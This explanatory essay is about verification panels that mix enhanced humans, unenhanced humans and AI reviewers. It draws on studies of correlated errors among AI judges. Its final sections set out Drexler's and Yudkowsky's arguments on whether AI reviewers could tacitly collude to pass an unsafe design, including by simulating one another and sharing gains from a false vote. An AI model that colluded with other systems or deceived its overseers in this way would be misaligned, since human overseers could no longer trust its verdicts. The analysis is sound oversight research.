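# Mixing enhanced humans, unenhanced humans and AI reviewers on one verification panel

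## What a mixed verification panel is and why it is proposed

A verification panel decides whether a piece of research is sound before anyone relies on it. A mixed panel has three kinds of members. Enhanced reviewers are people whose intelligence has been raised well above the natural range of researchers by biological or technical means. Unenhanced reviewers are competent human experts, and AI reviewers are systems that judge the work and report flaws.

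The idea is part of a debate about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people want. Some people who think alignment is too hard for today's researchers propose raising human intelligence first and leaving the problem to the enhanced people. Everyone else would then have to decide whether to trust a solution that few of them could follow. Enhanced researchers could check one another's work, but they might share blind spots or protect one another. Including unenhanced humans and AI reviewers is one possible safeguard.

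### The enhancement plan

The best-known version of the plan comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue for enhancing humans in the book's online supplement, chiefly in *Why would making humans smarter help?* Alignment seems solvable in principle to them, but they think human researchers are not yet at a level where believing they have a solution is good evidence of having one. In most of science, mistaken beliefs do limited harm because failed experiments eventually correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone before anyone could correct it.

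Many AI researchers would like to have AI solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because they think an AI able to solve it would be smart enough to be dangerous, nobody has a source of correct answers to train it on, and nobody could check whether its proposal was safe. They would rather have human researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems, so their belief that a design works would be some evidence that it does.

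The plan requires AI companies to stop first, since even enhanced researchers could not win a race against them. It would then take a large number of those researchers years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether this would work, and they present enhancement as the most promising of several paths that deserve investment.

Proposed levels of enhancement vary. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement and writes online as tsvibt, set the goal at seven standard deviations above the mean in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. Natural variation would produce that level about once in 10^12 people. On the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, it is a score of 205. Benson-Tilsen's later essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) uses a looser threshold, counting a gain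 of 30 or 50 points as strong. The size of the gain matters for checking because the further the author of a piece of work is above its reviewers, the less of it they can follow.

### What enhancement can do in December 2026

No strongly enhanced researcher exists, and nothing now available comes near these targets. Companies do sell embryo selection, in which a laboratory reads the DNA of embryos from in vitro fertilisation and adds up thousands of small genetic effects into a prediction for each. Commercial screening for complex traits began in 2019, so the oldest children it helped to select are about seven at most. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) describes a sample report from one seller, Nucleus Genomics, with the line "IQ: +2 points". The company's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection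 by estimated IQ*, but nobody has measured such a gain. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that this kind of screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. In September 2026 the US advertising watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ and other traits, and Nucleus said it would appeal (The Biotech Times, *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims*, 2026). Editing the genes of embryos is further off. Columbia University researchers reported in June 2026 that they had edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments, but Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the technique is not ready for reproductive use. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiles Origin Genomics, which is still trying to show that repairing disease genes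 is worth the risk. Brain interfaces are also far from the target. tsvibt estimates that the implants of 2024 had fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million.

*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) allows 15 to 30 years for the reproductive technology to mature and at least 20 more for the children to grow up, which puts the benefits some 40 to 50 years away. Proponents reply, in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, that nobody should be so confident that AI with fully general abilities will arrive within a decade or two, and that enhancement is worth pursuing even if it probably will. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is meant to allow time for enhancement by stopping AI development first.

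### Whether enhanced people would share everyone else's aims

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would not pose a major "human alignment" problem, because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people. AI systems, even those that sound human, differ enormously from humans in how they think and what motivates them. They describe humans as coming "pre-aligned". A companion piece, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

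Yudkowsky and Soares concede a weaker problem, which economists call a principal-agent problem. People who delegate a task cannot see everything that those carrying it out are doing, and the two groups may want different things. This matters much more when the task is to create a superintelligence, and they call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. They expect the problem to be tractable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. That institution would presumably include a way of checking the researchers' work, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not describe one.

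Beren thinks aligning enhanced people would be harder than aligning AI. Clever human sociopaths already scheme and carry out coups, and power tends to corrupt people who started with decent values. AI developers can monitor a model's reasoning, pause the model, or return it to an earlier state, but nobody can do this to a brain. Nobody can copy a person who has proved trustworthy either, so each enhanced person is a new risk. Experiments on how genes shape character also take about 20 years to give a result.

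The two sides are partly picturing different things. Beren has in mind a population that could grow by ten million a year, to which society gradually hands over its science and economy. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a carefully chosen team, which is much easier to imagine selecting and supervising. But Beren's point about sociopaths still applies to a small team, because sociopaths have human brains too. Shared biology may make decent motives likely in an enhanced reviewer, but it doesn't guarantee them in any particular one.

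Another doubt is whether people's values converge as they think harder about them. In the 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls the idea that human values robustly converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most everyday cases with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Carlsmith also grants that a great many humans would do far better with the future than a misaligned AI would. The argument applies most strongly to someone with unchecked power, which a reviewer lacks. But a much smaller divergence is enough to spoil a panel's verdict, because a reviewer only has to want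 the work to pass for some reason other than its being sound.

Proponents acknowledge some of this danger. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) warns that if only a small portion of people can use an empowering technology, that minority "might start morally deviating" in ways the majority cannot regulate. tsvibt suggests making enhancement widely available, and in the second essay regards reserving it for the morally good as largely infeasible and ethically fraught. This is in tension with the requirement that the researchers be visibly altruistic from the start. The two positions are compatible only if researchers are selected later, when enhanced adults apply for the work. With embryo methods, selection could hardly happen earlier, because nobody can observe altruism in an embryo.

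### Why enhanced reviewers should not judge alone

One objection to AI-written solutions was that nobody could check them. If the plan succeeds and an enhanced researcher announces a solution, the same objection holds for anyone who cannot follow the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the researcher has better motives than an AI and better self-knowledge than an ordinary scientist, but an outsider has to take both on trust.

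Other enhanced researchers, the obvious people to ask, would probably have a lot in common with the author. The first generation would be small and come from a few programmes, perhaps using the same genetic scores, and its members may well have trained together. tsvibt raises the possibility that the method of enhancement itself shifts people's interests or values, and that people who know they are enhanced come to think differently about what to work on. Any of these could give the author and the reviewers the same blind spot. Their interests would also overlap, since a celebrated success would raise the standing of enhanced researchers generally and a public failure would hurt them all.

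Scientists in ordinary fields also share training and interests, but outsiders keep them reasonably honest because a rival or a graduate student may find a mistake. Outsiders could not have produced the work considered here and cannot fully follow it, though they may be able to check parts of it. Enhanced reviewers could therefore ignore a flaw, or help to hide it, with little risk that anyone would notice. This doesn't show that they would, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

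### The example panel

A mixed panel is meant to reduce that overlap. Suppose a seven-seat panel has three enhanced reviewers, two unenhanced reviewers and two AI reviewers. An enhanced author submits a design for a superintelligent system, with a long argument that it is safe, and the panel must pass or reject the design. Assume the enhanced reviewers can follow the whole argument. The unenhanced reviewers can follow some of the steps, ask questions and test a few predictions. The AI reviewers can read everything quickly and check many of the steps, but it is uncertain how far to trust their judgement on such work.

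No one type of member holds a majority, so the three enhanced reviewers need at least one more vote to reach four. How much protection this gives depends on why the other members vote as they do and on how strongly the members' errors correlate.

### Three ways to agree on a wrong verdict

Suppose the design is unsafe and all seven members vote to pass it.

Several reviewers may have made the same honest mistake without coordinating, which is called a shared error. Yudkowsky and Soares give alchemy as an example in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Seeming to know how to turn lead into gold ought to feel different from actually knowing, but alchemists at the skill level of the time could not tell the difference and were reliably fooled. A panel of alchemists could have passed a colleague's recipe in good faith.

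Deference means adopting another reviewer's verdict because of who gave it, instead of relying on one's own finding. tsvibt admits that deference is part of why he thinks enhancement lowers the risk from AI. The first reason he gives is "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so", followed by a string of independent arguments. Later in the essay, tsvibt counts a related pressure as a benefit, because AI developers would find it harder to carry on if a great many obviously smarter people told them that their work was extremely dangerous. On the example panel, that pressure could instead lead an unenhanced reviewer to pass a flawed design because three enhanced colleagues had praised it.

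Reviewers collude when they coordinate to give a verdict they know is false, to serve an aim of their own. In the feared power grab, for example, the design might contain a hidden provision that leaves the author's circle in control of the finished system. The enhanced reviewers would see it but keep quiet because they belong to the circle, and they would give the other four reviewers a share of the gains in exchange for their votes. Collusion can also be tacit, without any communication, if each member correctly predicts what the others will do. It is disputed whether collusion would be harder for members as different as humans and AI systems.

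| What happened | What the members privately think | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| The design is safe and each member checked it | It is safe | 7–0 to pass |
| Shared error | It is safe | 7–0 to pass |
| Deference | Most have no finding of their own, or set it aside | 7–0 to pass |
| Collusion | It is unsafe | 7–0 to pass |

The vote count cannot distinguish between the last three rows. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after the vote equal the odds before it times the ratio of the vote's probabilities under the two explanations. If shared error, deference or collusion affects the whole panel, a unanimous pass is close to certain, so the ratio is close to one. If shared error was six times as likely as collusion before the vote, it is still about six times as likely afterwards. A 7–0 vote could also result from a combination of causes, with three enhanced reviewers colluding, two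 unenhanced reviewers deferring to them and two AI reviewers honestly missing the flaw.

Telling these failures apart requires other evidence, such as what each member wrote down before hearing the others. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one failure can make another more likely. Open discussion lets a member who has found a flaw explain it to the rest, but it also tells the weaker members what the enhanced ones think and gives anyone inclined to collude a chance to arrange it.

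Nobody can yet run the example panel, so the evidence on whether it would be safer than seven enhanced reviewers comes from theory and from comparable cases, and some of those cases are closer than others. The questions are these:

- How many independent opinions do seven mixed seats contain?
- Do unlike members find it harder to collude than members of one kind?
- What can unenhanced reviewers catch in work beyond their level?
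- What do AI reviewers catch, and what do they miss?
- When do the other members drop their own findings and follow the enhanced reviewers?
- Could enhanced humans and AI reviewers collude against the unenhanced members?
- Which rules for votes, objections and audits get the most out of such a panel?

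## How many independent opinions a mixed panel holds

Even if all seven members of the example panel are honest and each reaches a verdict alone, their agreement can be worth much less than seven independent opinions, because reviewers who learned from the same material tend to make mistakes on the same items. How much less depends on the error correlation between members, which measures how strongly two members' errors tend to coincide, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

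### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking several reviewers goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In it, a group votes between two answers, one of which is right. Each member is right with the same probability p, and the members' errors are independent, so one member's error gives no information about whether the others are wrong. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse.

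Seven independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 87% of the time. All seven are wrong about once in 4,600 cases, so a unanimous pass from them would be very strong evidence. If each were right 40% of the time instead, the majority would be correct only 29% of the time.

These results depend heavily on the reviewers making errors independently. If the seven 70% reviewers always made the same errors, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one reviewer, and they would be unanimously wrong in the other 30% of cases. Real panels fall between full independence and identical errors.

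### The effective number of reviewers

Survey statisticians face the same problem when neighbours give similar answers, so that a hundred interviews in one street contain less information than a hundred across a country. The formula they use, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965, also works for reviewers:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of reviewers, r is the average error correlation over all pairs, and n_eff, the effective number of reviewers, is how many fully independent reviewers would give as much information as the panel.

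The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each reviewer's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. The average of k errors with correlation r has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)r), which is larger than v/k when r is above zero. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. The panel counts as k independent reviewers when r = 0 and as one reviewer when r = 1. For any r above zero, n_eff approaches 1/r as the panel grows but never exceeds it.

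If seven reviewers of one kind have a correlation of 0.6 between them, their effective number of independent opinions, n_eff, is 7/4.6, or about 1.5. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could not raise it above 1.7.

The example panel has 21 pairs of members. Five are pairs of the same kind (three enhanced, one unenhanced and one AI), and 16 are pairs of different kinds. Assume 0.6 within kinds and 0.2 across them. The average is (5 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.2)/21, or 0.295, which gives an n_eff of about 2.5. These correlations are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the result is sensitive to the correlation across kinds:

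| Assumed correlation across kinds | Average over all 21 pairs | Effective number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (kind makes no difference) | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.295 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.8 |

On these assumptions, the kind of reviewer matters more than the number. The three enhanced members alone have an n_eff of 1.4. Adding four more enhanced members would raise it to 1.5, while adding two unenhanced and two AI members instead raises it to 2.5. Doubling every group in that mixed panel, to fourteen members, would raise it only to 2.7.

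### AI judges from different companies

Good measurements exist only for the panel's AI reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine large language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average error correlation was 0.39 and n_eff was 2.18.

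Kohli then simulated nine judges who had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but voted independently. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, but if they had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

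Two other sentence datasets gave an n_eff of 2.35 and 2.48, with accuracy 14.0 and 7.6 points below the independent prediction. The best single judge beat the whole panel on both. A fourth test, in which the models picked the better of two responses, gave an n_eff of 1.99. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also tried other ways of counting the votes, including weighting them by competence, but the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap.

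Kohli estimated an n_eff of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for groups of ten human annotators on the three sentence datasets, roughly twice the models' figure. But the comparison favours the humans in two ways. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from a crowd and treated the annotators as interchangeable, whereas colleagues who trained together would probably be more alike. And because the human majority defines the right answer, a mistake that most of the annotators share counts as correct. The same figure would overstate the independence of three enhanced reviewers from one programme.

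Using models from different companies did not make their opinions much more independent. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

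Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture or were close in size. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. The reason for this is less clear. Kim and colleagues point to other research in which different models represented information internally in similar ways, which might lead them to the same mistakes. Another possible explanation is that accurate models have few errors left, and some of these come from questions that mislead everyone or from mistakes in the answer key.

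Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although the three models came from different companies, together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

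A reviewer can also share errors with the author of the work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In the example panel, the author and three of the reviewers are enhanced. Suppose the author and a reviewer would each get 20% of the steps in an argument wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the reviewer would miss 20% of the author's mistakes. The reviewer would miss 36% if the errors had a correlation of 0.2, and 68% if the correlation were 0.6. An equally able reviewer of another kind could therefore be much more useful than a fourth enhanced one.

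### Peer review by eight models

Reviewing papers tests research judgement much more directly than classifying sentences does. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They compared the models with the recorded human judgements at four stages: independent review, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among reviewers, and the decision of the area chair, a senior academic who weighs the reviews.

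A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even when Wei and colleagues pooled everything the eight models had written, the combined text omitted 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

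After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study. Nine AI systems then acted as area chair. When they worked from AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions. The figure was roughly half that, 5.8%, when they worked from human reviews, even though AI systems still made every decision.

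Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, prompts that highlighted the missed weaknesses, and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

The results all judge the models against human opinion, which is far from reliable in peer review. The main measure of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for flaws that only they noticed. The results are therefore good evidence that the models resemble one another more than human reviewers do, but weaker evidence that the humans were right where the two groups differed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation (2026)* also found less diversity of perspective among AI reviewers than among human ones, using papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference.

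Planting errors in papers gives a study a known standard for scoring reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Pooling works far better here than in Kohli's study because Litvak counted an error as caught if any one system found it, whereas in a vote most of the judges must be right. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate if a panel acted on every complaint.

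### Whether hard items explain the shared errors

Reviewers may also fail together simply because some items are hard for everyone. The cause makes no difference to a single verdict, since a panel that misses a well-hidden flaw passes an unsafe design either way, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. If AI reviewers fail together because they had similar training, a person with a different background may catch what they miss. If the flaw is hard for any mind at that level, a different kind of reviewer will probably miss it too.

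Kohli tested this by sorting the items into three difficulty levels, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and letting the simulated judges make more errors on the harder ones. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap. Using ten levels raised that to 13.5%, and across all the datasets at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models had an n_eff of only 2.67. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how weaker models performed. Adjusting for it left the average correlation between leading models at 0.47 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

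Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached nearly the opposite result. Across 27,842 items, the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After adjustment for difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero. Zinner concludes that most of the joint failure was consistent with shared difficulty. In a newer panel of ten systems, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

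Much of the conflict probably comes from how each study measures difficulty. Zinner used an item-response model, a statistical method from educational testing that normally estimates a question's difficulty from the test-takers' own answers. When all the test-takers are AI models, a false belief that nearly all of them picked up in training makes the questions about it look hard, so adjusting for difficulty also removes the shared error. Kohli's measure uses disagreement among human annotators, so it can identify items that people find easy but models get wrong together. A human member would help on those items, so Kohli's control is more informative for a mixed panel. The measure is still rough, because disagreement may reflect ambiguous wording as much as difficulty. Some of the raw correlation between AI reviewers is likely due to difficulty, which changing the panel's membership would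 not remove.

### Humans and AI systems together

The best evidence that mixing different kinds of reviewers can help comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written cases with 40,762 diagnoses by physicians and gave the same cases to five language models. Each physician or model could offer a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The members never talked to one another; the researchers combined their lists by computer, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and more accurate sources.

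Groups that mixed physicians and models beat groups of only physicians or only models. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models improved the result. Adding a single physician to any of the five models also improved it, although four of the models were better than the average physician. The gain came from physicians and models making different errors. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30 to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were.

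The published percentages imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the errors of the best model and those of the average physician. The model missed the diagnosis in 34% of cases and the physician in 49%. If their errors were unrelated, both would have missed it in 17% of cases, but both missed it in about 24%.

A study of fake photographs gives a similar number. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef showed 136 lay people and four AI models real and AI-generated pictures of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. Error correlations were 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between humans and models. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they accepted most of the fakes from the better image generators. People made both kinds of mistake about equally often, and they did worst on receipts, the category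 in which the best model did best.

Comments on scientific papers show the same contrast. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* compared human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, with the help of 45 scientists. A second human reviewer repeated 25.8% of the first one's specific criticisms and an AI reviewer repeated 27.1%, so an AI reviewer differed from a human about as much as another human did. AI reviewers overlapped with each other much more than human reviewers did.

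If 0.3 is the right order of magnitude for pairs of different kinds, the example panel's effective number of reviewers is 2.2 instead of 2.5, which is still better than 1.5. Both sets of numbers need discounting before they apply to a verification panel. The physicians competed with models from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper bound for clinical practice, because editors had picked the cases partly for their educational value. Diagnosis also has thousands of possible answers, so those who are wrong tend to give different answers, while those who are right give the same one. When a panel must pass or reject a design, there is only one wrong vote, so reviewers who make different mistakes can still agree on it.

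### The missing figures for enhanced reviewers

Fifteen of the example panel's 21 pairs include at least one enhanced reviewer. All the evidence so far is about the other six. Nobody can yet measure how strongly enhanced people's errors correlate with other reviewers' errors, and there are reasonable arguments for both high and low correlations.

Enhanced and unenhanced reviewers would have the same kind of brain and have read many of the same papers, so they would probably share some blind spots. But enhancement is meant to remove some ordinary human errors, and the errors that remain might be quite different from those of unenhanced reviewers.

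How often enhanced people would share AI reviewers' errors depends on why accurate models make similar errors. If the models' remaining errors are ones any very capable thinker would make, enhanced people would make them too. If the errors come from similar training data and methods, enhanced people would probably avoid many of them. Enhanced reviewers from a few small programmes could easily be more similar to one another than the assumed 0.6.

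Hossain and colleagues offer a loose analogy for pairs of unequal ability. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The correlation is low partly because the two groups differ so much in accuracy, which makes it weaker evidence for seating unenhanced reviewers beside enhanced ones. The leading models were right 89% of the time on average and the small ones 66%. With error rates that far apart, the correlation could not exceed about 0.5 even if the weaker model made every one of the stronger model's errors. A weak reviewer can have a low correlation with a strong one largely because the weak one is also wrong in many cases where the strong one is right.

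Once enhanced reviewers existed, a panel could measure these correlations by testing its members on work already known to be sound or unsound. But most such work would be routine, and reviewers might err quite differently on the first design for a safe superintelligence. An average correlation can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. Three enhanced reviewers who shared a blind spot would be such a subgroup.

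### Independent members who are often wrong

Condorcet's theorem requires members who are right more often than not, and n_eff does not measure whether they are. Someone who votes by tossing a coin is perfectly independent but contributes nothing. The lay people in the photograph study came close to this with the most convincing generator, recognising 48.5% of its fakes. The models recognised 5.9%, and the humans did better only because they guessed more evenly between real and fake.

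Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small, weaker models to a panel of six leading AI judges raised n_eff from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, with an n_eff of only 1.41. On a second dataset, where the leading models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate than those three, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

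The table shows this trade-off for the example panel by giving the chance of a correct majority. It assumes that each enhanced reviewer is right 90% of the time, and that the other four members are independent of them and of each other. The independence assumption favors the mixed panel.

| | Three enhanced reviewers alone | With four members right 60% of the time | With four members right 70% of the time |
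|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced reviewers err independently | 97.2% | 92.3% | 96.4% |
| Enhanced reviewers always err together | 90.0% | 89.0% | 91.7% |

Members who are right 60% of the time make the verdict worse in both rows. Members who are right 70% of the time improve it only if the enhanced reviewers tend to be wrong on the same cases. On work beyond their level, unenhanced reviewers may be right less than 60% of the time on the overall question of whether a design is safe.

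A reviewer whose errors are less correlated with the author's can still miss more of the author's mistakes. An enhanced reviewer who was wrong about 20% of steps, and whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the author's, missed 68% of the author's mistakes. A weaker reviewer who is wrong about half of the steps would miss 70% of them even with a correlation of 0.2. The weaker reviewer would still catch 30%, probably including some that the enhanced reviewers overlooked. In a simple majority vote, the enhanced members could override such a finding with the help of one other vote. The finding is much more useful if the weaker reviewer can point to the faulty step and show the others why it fails.

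## Whether unlike members find it harder to collude

A reviewer who can point to a faulty step helps only if the other members want it found. The reviewers considered so far were honest, but colluding reviewers would see the flaw and vote to pass the design anyway. One reason to mix the panel is that people who trained together and share an interest can presumably agree on a lie more easily than strangers who want different things.

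Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has made this argument in detail about AI systems. Yudkowsky thinks it fails for sufficiently capable minds. Neither has tested it, but economists have run experiments on the related question of whether unlike sellers find it harder to keep prices high.

### Drexler's argument

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, asked whether people could safely use superintelligent question-answering systems to work on AI safety. A common objection is that nobody could trust such a system, and that having several of them check one another would not help because they would all cooperate against the humans. Drexler's answer has four premises:

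1. Each system may be untrustworthy, and may give deceptive answers in pursuit of goals of its own.
2. Because the systems are digital, developers can control what information reaches each one, both in training and in use.
3. Whether several such systems can keep up a joint deception depends on their circumstances. Some circumstances make it easy and others make it very hard.
4. Developers can choose the circumstances that make it hard, and would often do so anyway for ordinary engineering reasons.

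Drexler concludes that a group of systems can be trustworthy even if no single member is. The 2019 report lists five pairs of circumstances that affect collusion. A 2025 version, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds communication as a sixth pair. The last column of the table scores the example panel, assuming the design needs four of seven votes to pass.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | The example panel |
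|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Helps: there are seven members |
| Sensitivity to defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Helps: four colluders can ignore three honest members |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Partly disrupts: there are three kinds of members, but the three enhanced ones are alike |
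| Communication | Any two actors can talk freely | Information passes through limited channels | Helps among the five humans; the panel can restrict the two AI reviewers |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions, with visible actions | Single decisions, with limited visibility | Depends on how often the panel meets and whether it publishes votes |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows all of the above | Members lack knowledge that matters for strategy | Helps: the humans know who the members are and how the vote works |

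The panel does badly on this list. Mixing the members directly changes only the third row, and even there it leaves three similar people who need one more vote. Mixing also helps indirectly, because Drexler's second premise applies to the AI reviewers. A panel can start a fresh copy of an AI reviewer for each verdict, show it only the design, and record everything it writes. Nobody can erase an enhanced person's memory between verdicts or stop two of them from meeting privately.

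Drexler's fourth premise is quite persuasive for AI systems. A developer who wants good answers will naturally have several different systems propose solutions and others look for faults, and any one of the critics might expose a deception. A fixed model used on a series of problems makes each decision without information about the others, and giving each system only what its task requires keeps it ignorant of the wider situation. A human panel gets few of these benefits without special effort, and some of that effort would make the reviewing worse, because reviewers who know little about the project and never talk to one another are less likely to understand the design.

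Drexler was answering the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude. One workable arrangement in which they don't is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show that a given arrangement is safe. Drexler accepts, for instance, that copies of one model might support one another's deceptions, and that people should sometimes count several copies as a single source of information. If the example panel's two AI reviewers were copies of one model, they would be a second group of similar members.

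Critics have also questioned whether adding members makes collusion harder. Dictators tend to keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle gives a rebel more people to recruit from. Drexler replies that large conspiracies are still harder for humans to sustain, since any member can defect. Which effect is stronger depends on how many votes the conspirators need. Enlarging a panel makes collusion much harder if they need every vote, but gives them more people to ask if they need only a fixed number.

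### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Drexler with an example of 20 entities, all much smarter than the people trying to set them against one another. Each would do better if all 20 cooperated than if all 20 defected. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect that humans could get them to defect anyway.

The entities could collude tacitly even if their communication were restricted. Each could simulate a range of minds that the others might have, estimate how likely those minds were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was above some threshold.

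Different objectives would not prevent collusion either, unless every gain for one member were an equal loss for the other. Suppose an enhanced reviewer and an AI reviewer each want sole control of the finished system. If the panel rejects the design, neither gets anything. If both vote to pass it and then compete for control, each might have an even chance of winning. Both prefer that chance to nothing, so they have a reason to cooperate even though they want incompatible things. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can build AI systems with objectives opposed precisely enough to remove that reason.

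Suppose a reviewer who votes falsely gains g if the design passes and loses L if the scheme fails and is exposed. If p is the probability that enough others join in, the reviewer can expect to gain from a false vote when pg is greater than (1 − p)L, or when p is greater than L/(g + L). If L is four times g, p must be above 0.8.

Each member of a four-vote coalition relies on three others. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of them, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all three join is 0.86, which is high enough for the reviewer to vote falsely. At 90% the probability falls to 0.73, which is too low, so the reviewer votes honestly. If the scheme needed all seven votes, even 95% confidence in each of the other six would give a probability of only 0.74.

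In these terms, Drexler's conditions lower p or raise L, while Yudkowsky expects p to approach one as minds get better at predicting one another. Drexler had considered a version of this worst case in 2019, in which nearly isolated superintelligences infer that others like themselves exist and decide to collude. Drexler argued that systems clever enough to infer this would also infer that they faced systems unlike themselves, including competitors and hostile judges, and would recognize that joint deception was risky or infeasible.

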